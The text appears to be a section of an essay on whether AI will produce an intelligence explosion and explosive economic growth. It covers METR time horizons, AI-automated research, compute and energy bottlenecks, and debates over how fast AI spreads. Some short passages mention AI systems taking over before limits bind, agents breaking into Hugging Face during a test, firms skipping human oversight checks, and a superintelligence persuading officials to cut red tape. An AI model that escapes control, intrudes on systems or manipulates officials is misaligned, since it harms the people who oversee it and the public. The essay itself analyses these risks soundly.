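A year later METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. The horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but every 89 days from 2024 onwards. METR later corrected recent values downwards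 by up to 20 per cent. It considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models reached that level in the spring of 2026.

So Thorstad's challenge has been met, at least for the kinds of computer work that METR tests. The doubling time has also shortened, which looks like faster than exponential growth. But a time horizon can grow enormously while the system changes little. If an AI system has a 10 per cent chance of ruining its work in any given hour, its horizon, the length of task it has an even chance of finishing, is about six and a half hours. If the risk falls to 1 per cent an hour, the horizon is 69 hours, and at 0.1 per cent it is 693. The horizon has grown about a hundredfold, while the chance of getting through an hour without ruining the work has risen from 90 to 99.9 per cent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that an infinite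 horizon would require only perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test. A system could achieve that and still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

Chess has the opposite problem because its ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady gain in points is exponential growth in the odds. Thorstad counts the progress of chess programs as linear, but someone else could call the same results exponential.

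The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has risen in roughly a straight line since 2024, by 14 or 15 points a year according to Epoch AI. Cunningham and colleagues treat this score, too, as the logarithm of capability. A gain of 14 points would then multiply capability by more than a million, and nobody thinks AI systems become a million times as intelligent every year. Cunningham and colleagues use the scale for convenience, and their conclusion does not depend on it.

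A fairer test is whether the same gain, on the same scale, takes less time as AI does more of the research. Epoch AI found that its index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024, but AI agents were doing little research at that time. The pace has stayed about the same since, although companies have used AI far more and spent far more on research. This supports Thorstad's argument better than his chess ratings do, but it isn't decisive because the index might take some time to show a recent change in pace.

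### AI research done by AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's engineers went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to letting agents write whole files. Cunningham and colleagues, citing the same document, report that the code each engineer added per day grew roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models did better than the researchers 50 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This is some evidence that machines can choose experiments, although Anthropic was judging its own product.

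The median OpenAI researcher spent almost nothing a day on coding agents in February 2026 and roughly $600 a day by late August, according to an OpenAI chart that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison 2026). Anthropic announced in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings.

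Most of these figures measure how much researchers use AI, not how much faster they make progress. An engineer who adds eight times as much code has not necessarily made eight times as many discoveries. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. If AI leads a quarter of the work and the pace has not doubled, either the part it leads matters less than the rest or the remaining human work is limiting the pace.

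Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI would have to help with research before acceleration became self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep getting faster even if companies hired nobody and bought no more chips. Doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch's index. With r at 1, progress will slow down unless those points at least double the research effort, which requires each point to increase it by about 15 per cent.

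They then estimate how much AI has helped. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's best public model had since gained 16 points, and staff surveyed about Claude Mythos Preview said Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent a point, short of 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff were very likely exaggerating. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

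So the feedback is probably not self-sustaining yet, though they think it is getting stronger. The conclusion also depends heavily on r. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15 per cent to about 7 per cent. The staff's fourfold figure would then mean that the acceleration is already self-sustaining, while the gains from METR's survey would mean that it is not. Two of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), call their estimates "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

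Forecasters have been cautious too. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the combined growth rate of computing power and software efficiency would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8 per cent.

AI might also speed up only part of the research. Agents do best where a program can check the result, such as in making code run faster. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, and many researchers say that agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easy improvements. Some of these improvements run out quickly, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Machines could then improve quickly at mathematics and programming but slowly at work whose quality is hard to check.

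### Fast progress without an explosion

Thorstad argues that slower growth would make it harder for one AI system to dominate the world, because rivals would have more time to compete and people would have more time to learn and react. This is true if progress is slow, but an r below 1 only means that each doubling takes longer than the last, and the first few could still be very quick.

The table assumed that the first doubling takes a year. If huge numbers of AI researchers working day and night cut that to a month, and r is 0.8, ten doublings take about two years, and the first five take just over seven months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a simpler case, in which AI makes research ten times as fast and the speed never increases again. Every year would then bring a decade's worth of progress without an explosion.

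## Material and economic bottlenecks

The time experiments take to run limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which people spend 90 thinking and programming and 10 waiting for an experiment to run. If AI does the thinking and programming instantly, the project still takes 10 hours, so AI can make it at most ten times as fast. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times as fast as people, the project takes 19 hours, which is only about five times as fast.

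A bottleneck is a step that nobody can speed up and that therefore limits the whole process. Critics of singularity predictions argue that machines may not improve ever faster if AI research has bottlenecks, and that even very capable machines may take a long time to gain much power over society if the rest of the economy has them.

### How easily one input replaces another

A researcher who thinks harder may need fewer experiments, so thinking can sometimes replace waiting, though the example assumes it can't. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If machine work becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to human work, the elasticity is the percentage by which firms increase the ratio of machine work to human work. It is very high for two brands of brick but close to zero for bricks and mortar, because a builder who has run out of mortar can't use extra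 bricks in its place.

Suppose an economy uses machine work M and human work H, gives them equal weight, and starts with one unit of each. Economists often use this formula for its output:

Output = (½M^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 2 ÷ (1/M + 1/H). As machine work grows without limit, 1/M approaches zero and output approaches 2, so unlimited machine work can at most double output. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½ and the formula becomes (½√M + ½√H)². At an elasticity of exactly 1, it becomes √(M × H). Output has no ceiling in either of these cases.

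| Machine work | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 1 | Output at elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

An elasticity below 1 always puts a ceiling on output, but the ceiling may be high. If human work has a weight of one-tenth instead of a half, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 is ten times the starting output.

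### Weak links in the economy

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply this reasoning to the whole economy by assuming an elasticity of substitution below 1 between tasks. The essential tasks that are hardest to improve then limit how much the economy gains from improving the others. The paper builds on the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast-rising productivity tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Farms produce far more food per worker than they used to, but people do not eat correspondingly more. They spend the savings on other things, including services that are hard to improve.

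By the chapter's figures, the fastest computer of 2016 did more than 100 billion times as many calculations a second as the machine at Bletchley Park in 1943. Power stations improved only modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much more they can improve. Economic growth did not speed up. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the internet, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises a recent essay by Charles Jones, who co-wrote the chapter.

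Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much output would rise if machines did some tasks in unlimited quantity and nothing else changed. If those tasks make up a share s of the economy and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is e, output grows by a factor of (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(e ÷ (1 − e)). Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so at an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would add only about 2 per cent to output. They then suppose that machines take over all work that people could do remotely on a computer, which they treat as a third of the economy. Output rises by a little under a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, the value they prefer, but more than triples at 0.75. The result therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody knows precisely.

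The calculation also assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them as productively as the people and equipment already there, the input to those tasks would rise by half. At an elasticity of 0.3, output would then rise by nearly 80 per cent. Accountants can't become electricians overnight, and electricians need tools and vans, so the true figure probably lies between the two estimates.

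An economy can automate nearly everything without growing ever faster. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Automation approaches 100 per cent, but growth settles at a steady rate and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks they do are essential and expensive.

But if machines take over the last task too, growth keeps accelerating. If they also do all the research, and existing knowledge helps them find more, income in theory reaches infinity in a finite time.

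### Nordhaus's six tests

The Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that economic growth had begun to accelerate towards a singularity. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), a draft of an article he published in 2021, he defines the singularity as the time when growth passes 20 per cent a year. His model has two inputs, labour and fast-improving "information capital", such as computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, information capital accounts for a growing share of production and growth accelerates without limit. He derived six tests from the model and applied them to American data.

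| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | It is close to 1, and the data can't show which side it is on | Ambiguous |
| Productivity grows faster and faster | Growth peaked in the 1950s and has been slow since 1970 | Negative |
| Owners of capital receive a rising share of income | The share has risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
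| Capital grows ever faster compared with output | It has fallen slowly compared with output since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital makes up a rising share of all capital | The share is rising | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Official statistics hide rapid productivity growth outside information technology | He found no broad sign of it | Negative |

The dates are extrapolations. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year once capital receives about 80 per cent of income, which would happen around 2100 if capital's share kept rising at its recent rate. He also examined consumer spending in 89 categories since 1929 and found that people tended to spend a slightly smaller share of their money on the goods whose prices fell fastest, which slowed overall growth by about a tenth of a percentage point a year.

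The introduction to the published article, reprinted in Climateer Invest's *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), calls the conclusion that the singularity is not near "tentative" and offers the tests as a source of early warning. It's doubtful that the warning would come very early. Extending capital's share in a straight line assumes that its growth won't accelerate, although the tests are supposed to detect acceleration. The draft's data also end around 2015, long before firms could buy AI that writes software. One participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the article, counts the tests as evidence against an early singularity but objects that they rest on a small amount of fairly short-term data.

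Nordhaus himself warned against assuming that AI will affect the economy as the steam engine did. He pointed out that output per pilot doubles when an airline goes from two pilots in an aeroplane to one, but becomes infinite when it goes from one to none. If he is right, the long history of machines that helped workers is weak evidence about machines that replace them completely.

### The case for explosive growth

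Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, with machines gradually taking over tasks in production and research. In one version, machines everywhere keep improving at the rate they have in American private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and people in 2060 are just 13 per cent richer than they would have been without the acceleration. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

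Both versions use the same low elasticity, so weak links can slow an explosion without preventing it. The simulations' reliability also depends on their history of automation, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in which years. They call this step a "heroic measurement" and warn that their numbers may change.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, which economists take far more seriously than people in AI do. Bayesian Investor sides with the optimists in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). He found much of a talk by Jones sensible, but expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040 because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

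Such forecasts start from the fact that money can't quickly produce more people. A firm that doubles its machines but not its staff usually gets less than twice the output. If AI can do the staff's work, the firm can buy more labour as well as more machines, and a richer economy can also pay for more research, which raises output again. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that doubling every input could then more than double output. They add that the AI workforce could grow very quickly, and that automating many tasks in a short period would itself raise output greatly. They think growth could plausibly become about ten times as fast. At 30 per cent annual growth instead of 3, an economy would double in less than three years rather than 23.

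Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to the idea that AI automation could cause explosive economic growth, including regulation and shortages of land and energy. They concluded that none decisively rules out such growth, but that nobody should be very confident of it, partly because those shortages are hard to estimate.

Jones and Tonetti say people will probably go on doing some kinds of work for decades, such as rewiring an old building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If robots become able to do this work, the weak links disappear, so the economists' argument rests partly on doubts about the first premise, that machines will match human abilities. Those doubts are much more reasonable for physical work over the next twenty years than for all work over the next hundred.

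Firms can also get around a weak link by reorganising the work. Supermarkets replaced most counter assistants by letting customers fetch goods from open shelves, which didn't require a machine that could do the assistants' job. An elasticity measured over a few years may miss such changes, so substitution could prove easier in the long run than it looks now.

### Computing power for AI research

Cunningham and colleagues list several inputs to AI research that might run short, including human labour, data, and computing power for training models, running AI researchers and carrying out experiments. A shortage of computing power for experiments would be a particular problem for the idea that software alone could produce an intelligence explosion, because more efficient software makes it possible to run more AI researchers but doesn't supply more chips for their experiments.

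Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates how easily researchers can replace computing power, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. It uses data for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The elasticity is high if the companies responded by using much more computing power per employee. In the paper's first model, it is 2.58, which means that enough good researchers could largely make up for a shortage of computing power.

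Their second model counts large experiments instead of raw computing power. An idea that works on a small AI model may fail on a large one, so researchers may need tests nearly as big as the best models. Those models grew so fast that each test became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing became cheaper. Counted this way, the elasticity is about zero, which means extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

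The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a figure from a single report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. The first estimate also depends on how they calculated the price of computing. When they used a different method, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but by their own definition any value below 1 makes computing power a bottleneck.

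If the elasticity is above 1, whether progress speeds up depends on the returns to research. If it is below 1, extra AI researchers help less and less, and progress could keep accelerating only if new ideas became so much easier to find that even a fixed human staff would have made faster and faster progress. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

AI researchers might still find ways to need less computing power. If they could reliably predict how a full-sized model would behave from a test a thousandth of the size, the same chips could run a thousand useful tests instead of one. A fixed advantage of this kind would raise the limit set by computing power only once, but machines that kept getting better at such predictions might keep raising it.

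People can also be a bottleneck in research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes making AI cheaper to run from making it able to do more kinds of research tasks. Cheaper AI supplies more labour for tasks machines can already do, but this helps little if people still have to do the others. More capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so the shortage of chips might remain even if AI could do every research task.

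### Chips, electricity and local opposition

Companies can relieve a shortage of computing power by buying more computers, and they are spending heavily to do so. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. If that growth rate continued, their spending would pass $4 trillion in 2029, more than a tenth of current annual US GDP. Investors are unlikely to pay for that unless AI starts to earn very large sums.

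Chips have been scarce, but the supply is growing. Fortune reports that Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, took in $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, though higher prices may explain part of the increase. These chips need special fast memory, nearly all of which is made by three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A new factory for chips or memory takes years to build, and the most advanced chip factories need machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to make.

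Data centres need electricity too. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking puts the largest one in operation, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Power stations and transmission lines take years to build, and neighbours often object to them, and to data centres, because of noise, water use or higher bills. In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. Brown and Duguid had this sort of obstacle in mind, and money alone doesn't remove it. But a company that can't connect to the Texan grid may build its own power station or go to another state, so a local pause probably slows the industry much less than it slows a particular project.

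Engineers can also get more computing out of the same electricity. Nordhaus compares ENIAC, an early computer that used about 150 kilowatts, with a modern desktop machine, and finds that the energy needed per calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion. He concludes that better use of materials and smaller components can overcome the physical limits on accelerating growth. That may be too optimistic for an economy that also has to move heavy goods and heat houses, but the efficiency gains are a good reason not to treat a shortage of power stations as a fixed limit.

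### What a delay is worth

Some limits stop growth permanently, such as the maximum efficiency of heat engines and the size of the Earth. Most of the shortages of 2026 only delay growth, because chip factories eventually open and grid operators eventually connect data centres. Even a permanent limit may not protect human control, since machines could become powerful enough to take over long before they reach it.

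A delay in explosive growth is still useful if people use the time to prepare. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde (2026) summarises a talk in which Jones and Tonetti presented an earlier version of their work and projected explosive growth in about 75 years. Balsinde concludes that humanity may therefore have time to deal with inequality, politics and the existential risks of AI. Material bottlenecks may make this work easier, because chip factories and giant data centres are few, expensive and hard to hide, so governments know where to send inspectors.

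But AI could do harm, and people could lose control of it, even if the economy keeps growing at only 2 per cent a year. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI and may bring its dangers sooner. To make everyone rich, machines have to improve nearly every part of the economy, whereas someone who wants to do harm may need to break only one. Unlimited free software might add 2 per cent to output, but software that is superhuman at breaking into banks could do damage worth far more than that.

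Which input is scarce also matters. When it is human work, people have bargaining power. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations where some tasks always require people, workers eventually receive almost all the income. When the scarce input is chips or electricity, the income goes to its owners, and most people gain only time from the delay.

Human oversight is sometimes the scarce input. If AI does nine-tenths of a job instantly and the rest is a person checking the result, the only way to go faster is to check less. A company with a comfortable lead may be willing to wait for the check, but one that is falling behind will be tempted to skip it.

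## How fast new technology spreads through society

Chips and electricity limit how much AI can run, but people also have to find uses for it. The third step of the singularity argument is that machines' capability will quickly become power over society. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* makes the best-known case that this won't happen quickly. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, however fast the models improve.

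### What "normal" means

"AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls a technology normal if it changes society gradually, through people and institutions that decide how to use it. Electricity and the internet both qualify, so the term doesn't imply that AI is a minor invention. Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase to describe today's AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it. Including a recommendation makes their position harder to test, because events can refute only the description or the prediction.

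In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) tried to clear up some misunderstandings of their earlier essay. They don't think AI's effects will be predictable. Few people foresaw the mental harm that flattering chatbots would do to some users, and the election manipulation that many had predicted did not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't expect the technology to stall. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, interest in the essay surged, and they warned that the new converts might not have understood it. By the same reasoning, they said, a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt the essay.

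The case that humans will keep control of AI is consistent, but it means that an AI system's high test score is hardly evidence against it. Evidence about how quickly people put AI to use is much more relevant.

### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor split diffusion, the spread of AI products through firms and institutions, into early adoption and adaptation. With methods and products, these make four stages. Narayanan (2026) used software engineering as his example in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference.

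| Stage | Example in software | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models improve | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | Companies build coding agents | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | Programmers try the agents and learn to use them carefully | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Firms might write their own software instead of buying it | Organisations, laws and habits have to change |

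A programmer can start using a coding agent today, but Narayanan thinks adaptation takes decades and has not really started, even in software. In an example he calls speculation, agents make software so cheap that every team can have its own. Firms may then no longer need software companies, and people would have to work out new contracts and new jobs.

Safety concerns slow the spread of AI most where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Regulators and malpractice suits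 give hospitals good reason to be wary of such tools.

Slow use can also slow invention. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a review of the essay, compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after playing against itself for three hours. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop because engineers had to try each version on real roads and could not let it learn by crashing a million times. Narayanan and Kapoor think that much valuable knowledge, such as which drugs work, will also require slow trials in the real world.

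The AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. It argues that self-driving cars took so long because today's AI systems need far more examples than people do, and that future systems may not. This is a good reply about driving, but it works less well for drugs, since a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however fast the researcher learns.

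### The electric factory

The economic historian Paul David studied the spread of electric power to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. Yet David (1990) reports that in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3 per cent of homes had electric light. Both shares reached 50 per cent roughly twenty years later.

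In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried its motion to the machines. Factories had several floors so that more machines could be close to the engine. The machines stood where the belts could reach them, even if workers then had to carry parts back and forth. The engine had to run even when only one lathe was in use.

At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, or gave each group of machines a motor and kept the old shafts. This saved little. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in a light, single-storey building, and repair one while the others ran. But this layout required a new building, and scrapping a factory that still worked made no sense, so the new design appeared first in growing industries, such as tobacco and metal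 goods, and spread elsewhere as old buildings wore out. Narayanan says the design took 40 years to develop, and he expects AI to follow a similar course.

David (1989), a longer version of the paper, warned that the analogy between electricity and information technology has many limitations if people take it very literally. One is that a firm already has computers and an internet connection, so it can use AI without waiting for its old building to wear out. It may still have to change who does what, who checks the results and who is responsible for mistakes, which can also be slow. Another is that an AI system can advise a firm on how to reorganise, which an electric motor couldn't do. The electrification of factories is therefore good evidence that a useful technology can take decades to deliver its benefits, but weak evidence that AI will take as long.

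### How many firms use AI

The best American figures on AI use come from the Census Bureau, which asks firms with employees every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about AI "in any business function", which also covers simple tasks such as drafting emails. Dror Poleg, who charts the results, warns against reading the jump between the two versions as growth.

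Measured by the new question, 18 per cent of firms were using AI between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the survey's 2026 supplement on AI. By July the share was 22 per cent, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If it kept rising by four percentage points every eight months, half of all firms would be using AI by early 2031. It may well rise faster, since new technologies often spread slowly at first and then speed up. Measured by the old question, the share rose by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026).

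Firms have also been fairly good at predicting their own use of AI. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that at the start of 2025 about 9 per cent of firms planned to be using it within six months, and by the end of June about that many were. In the 2026 supplement, firms expected the share to reach 22 per cent within six months, and it roughly did.

Measured adoption depends heavily on whether one counts firms or people, since a bank with 50,000 employees and a plumber with two each count as one firm. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports much higher use among big firms, and Allen compares the figures for firms with a survey of individuals.

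| What is counted | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All firms with employees | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| The same firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Firms with at least 250 employees | 37% | Census Bureau |
| Very large firms in information, professional services and finance | 50–60% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
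| Individuals using generative AI for work | 41% | Allen |

People can use a chatbot at work before their employer has decided whether to adopt AI, which may explain part of the gap in use between individuals and firms. But firms answer yes whether they have used AI once to write a letter or have reorganised themselves around it. Of the firms that used AI, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer business functions.

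Hours of use show the depth of adoption better than the number of users does. A study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. It estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. Each end of that range is a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so the estimate is equivalent to assuming that people get a quarter more done in an hour with AI. These figures are two years old, and the hours have probably risen a good deal since.

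### More code, but not many more products

If AI speeds up one part of a job, the other parts may still limit the total output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured this in software, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

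Narayanan explained this sort of gap in an interview with Persuasion. About a third of a software engineer's work is deciding what to build, another third is writing the code, and the rest is checking, delivering and maintaining it. If AI wrote the code instantly and nothing else changed, a thirty-day project would take twenty days, and a team could finish 50 per cent more projects. A 30 per cent increase in releases is roughly what one would expect if AI had done much of the coding. Narayanan adds that AI already writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers keeps growing.

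His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, objected that new companies might organise themselves around AI from the start and need far fewer people to make decisions and check the work. The factories David studied support this objection, because the new design also appeared first in plants built from scratch. If Mounk is right, figures from existing firms may understate how fast AI will spread.

In slides for a World Bank conference, based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan gives radiology as another example. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan says the reason doesn't seem to be any identified skill at which radiologists outperform AI.

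AI has also been slow to affect profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a firm whose profit rose by 1 per cent counts the same as one whose profit doubled, so the effects could grow without the share changing. And if every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs, competition may force them all to lower prices, passing the benefit to customers.

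### Users and revenue

Consumers took up AI much faster than firms did. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and now has about 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly one in seven people worldwide.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1 per cent of users used one on any given day. When GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, use of the thinking models rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor count this as a success for product design. But millions of people also changed how they used AI almost at once, because they no longer had to select the model themselves.

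Revenue is stronger evidence of adoption than the number of users, since people don't usually keep paying for something they hardly use. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current rate projected over a full year) was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

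Their combined revenue is over $100 billion a year, which would be about a third of 1 per cent of American GDP even if all the customers were American. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly call this small for a technology they compare to electricity. But if that revenue tripled every year, as OpenAI's roughly did from 2024 to 2025, it would be nearly a tenth of American GDP within three years. Revenue can't keep tripling for long while most firms barely use AI, so either revenue growth will slow or AI will spread faster.

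### Who sets the pace

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the summer of 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply argues that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads, but Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious ones. A hospital may deliberate for months before buying a sepsis tool, but a doctor can consult ChatGPT between patients without asking permission. The reply also argues that AI fits easily into existing work because people can use it much as a lawyer uses a paralegal.

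The two sides disagree even about how much doctors use chatbots now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The two studies asked different questions, probably of different groups of doctors, so neither figure is strong evidence.

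Whether bold users set the pace depends on what cautious ones lose by waiting. Second Thoughts mentions Uber, which disregarded taxi laws and forced more careful rivals to compete with it. But a reckless hospital may get sued, and its neighbours lose nothing by waiting. In war, an army that waits may lose to one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about hospitals and courts, but we can infer little about armies from those cases.

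The AI Futures Project's story depends mainly on adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. The project points out that the American Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025, more than a year earlier than in *AI 2027*. It also cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees said they used AI at least several times a week.

The argument depends most on how AI laboratories use their own systems. A company that builds an AI system to do AI research can use it the same day, without waiting for wide adoption or a rebuilt economy. Its staff are experts, and regulators have little say over how they use it. If machines can improve themselves ever faster, they could do so before most firms have adopted AI. Figures on how many firms use AI are therefore no evidence against an intelligence explosion. In the AI Futures Project's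 account, the resulting superintelligence could then help remove the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A more intelligent model still needs someone to give it access to a bank or a power station. They also say that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene.

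The claim that new technology spreads slowly enough for people to react was easier to believe before July 2026. The agents that broke into Hugging Face that month were taking part in a test, and OpenAI had not sold them to anyone. Running agents inside a company could count as a kind of deployment, but then deployment can follow development within hours, and the slower stages come too late to give people time to react.

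### Slow change can still be strange

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, accepts that *AI as Normal Technology* may be right about AI's effects arriving gradually, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It argues that slow adoption is evidence about the institutions adopting AI rather than about AI itself. Earlier machines helped people act on their thoughts, whereas AI can do some of the thinking. The essay also disputes the comparison with electricity and personal computers, preferring social media, search engines and smartphones, which took years rather than decades to spread.

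*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about machines with minds like ours. Even if they took a long time to arrive, people would have to decide whether they were conscious and whether to give them legal rights, which were not questions anyone faced with the dynamo.

These objections are sound, and Narayanan and Kapoor can accept much of them. They admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, and they later signed a joint statement saying they expect AI to be able to automate most cognitive tasks in the long run. Slow change helps people keep control by giving them time to pass laws, retrain workers and notice mistakes. But it doesn't determine where the change ends, because a society could hand its decisions to machines over fifty years as well as over five.

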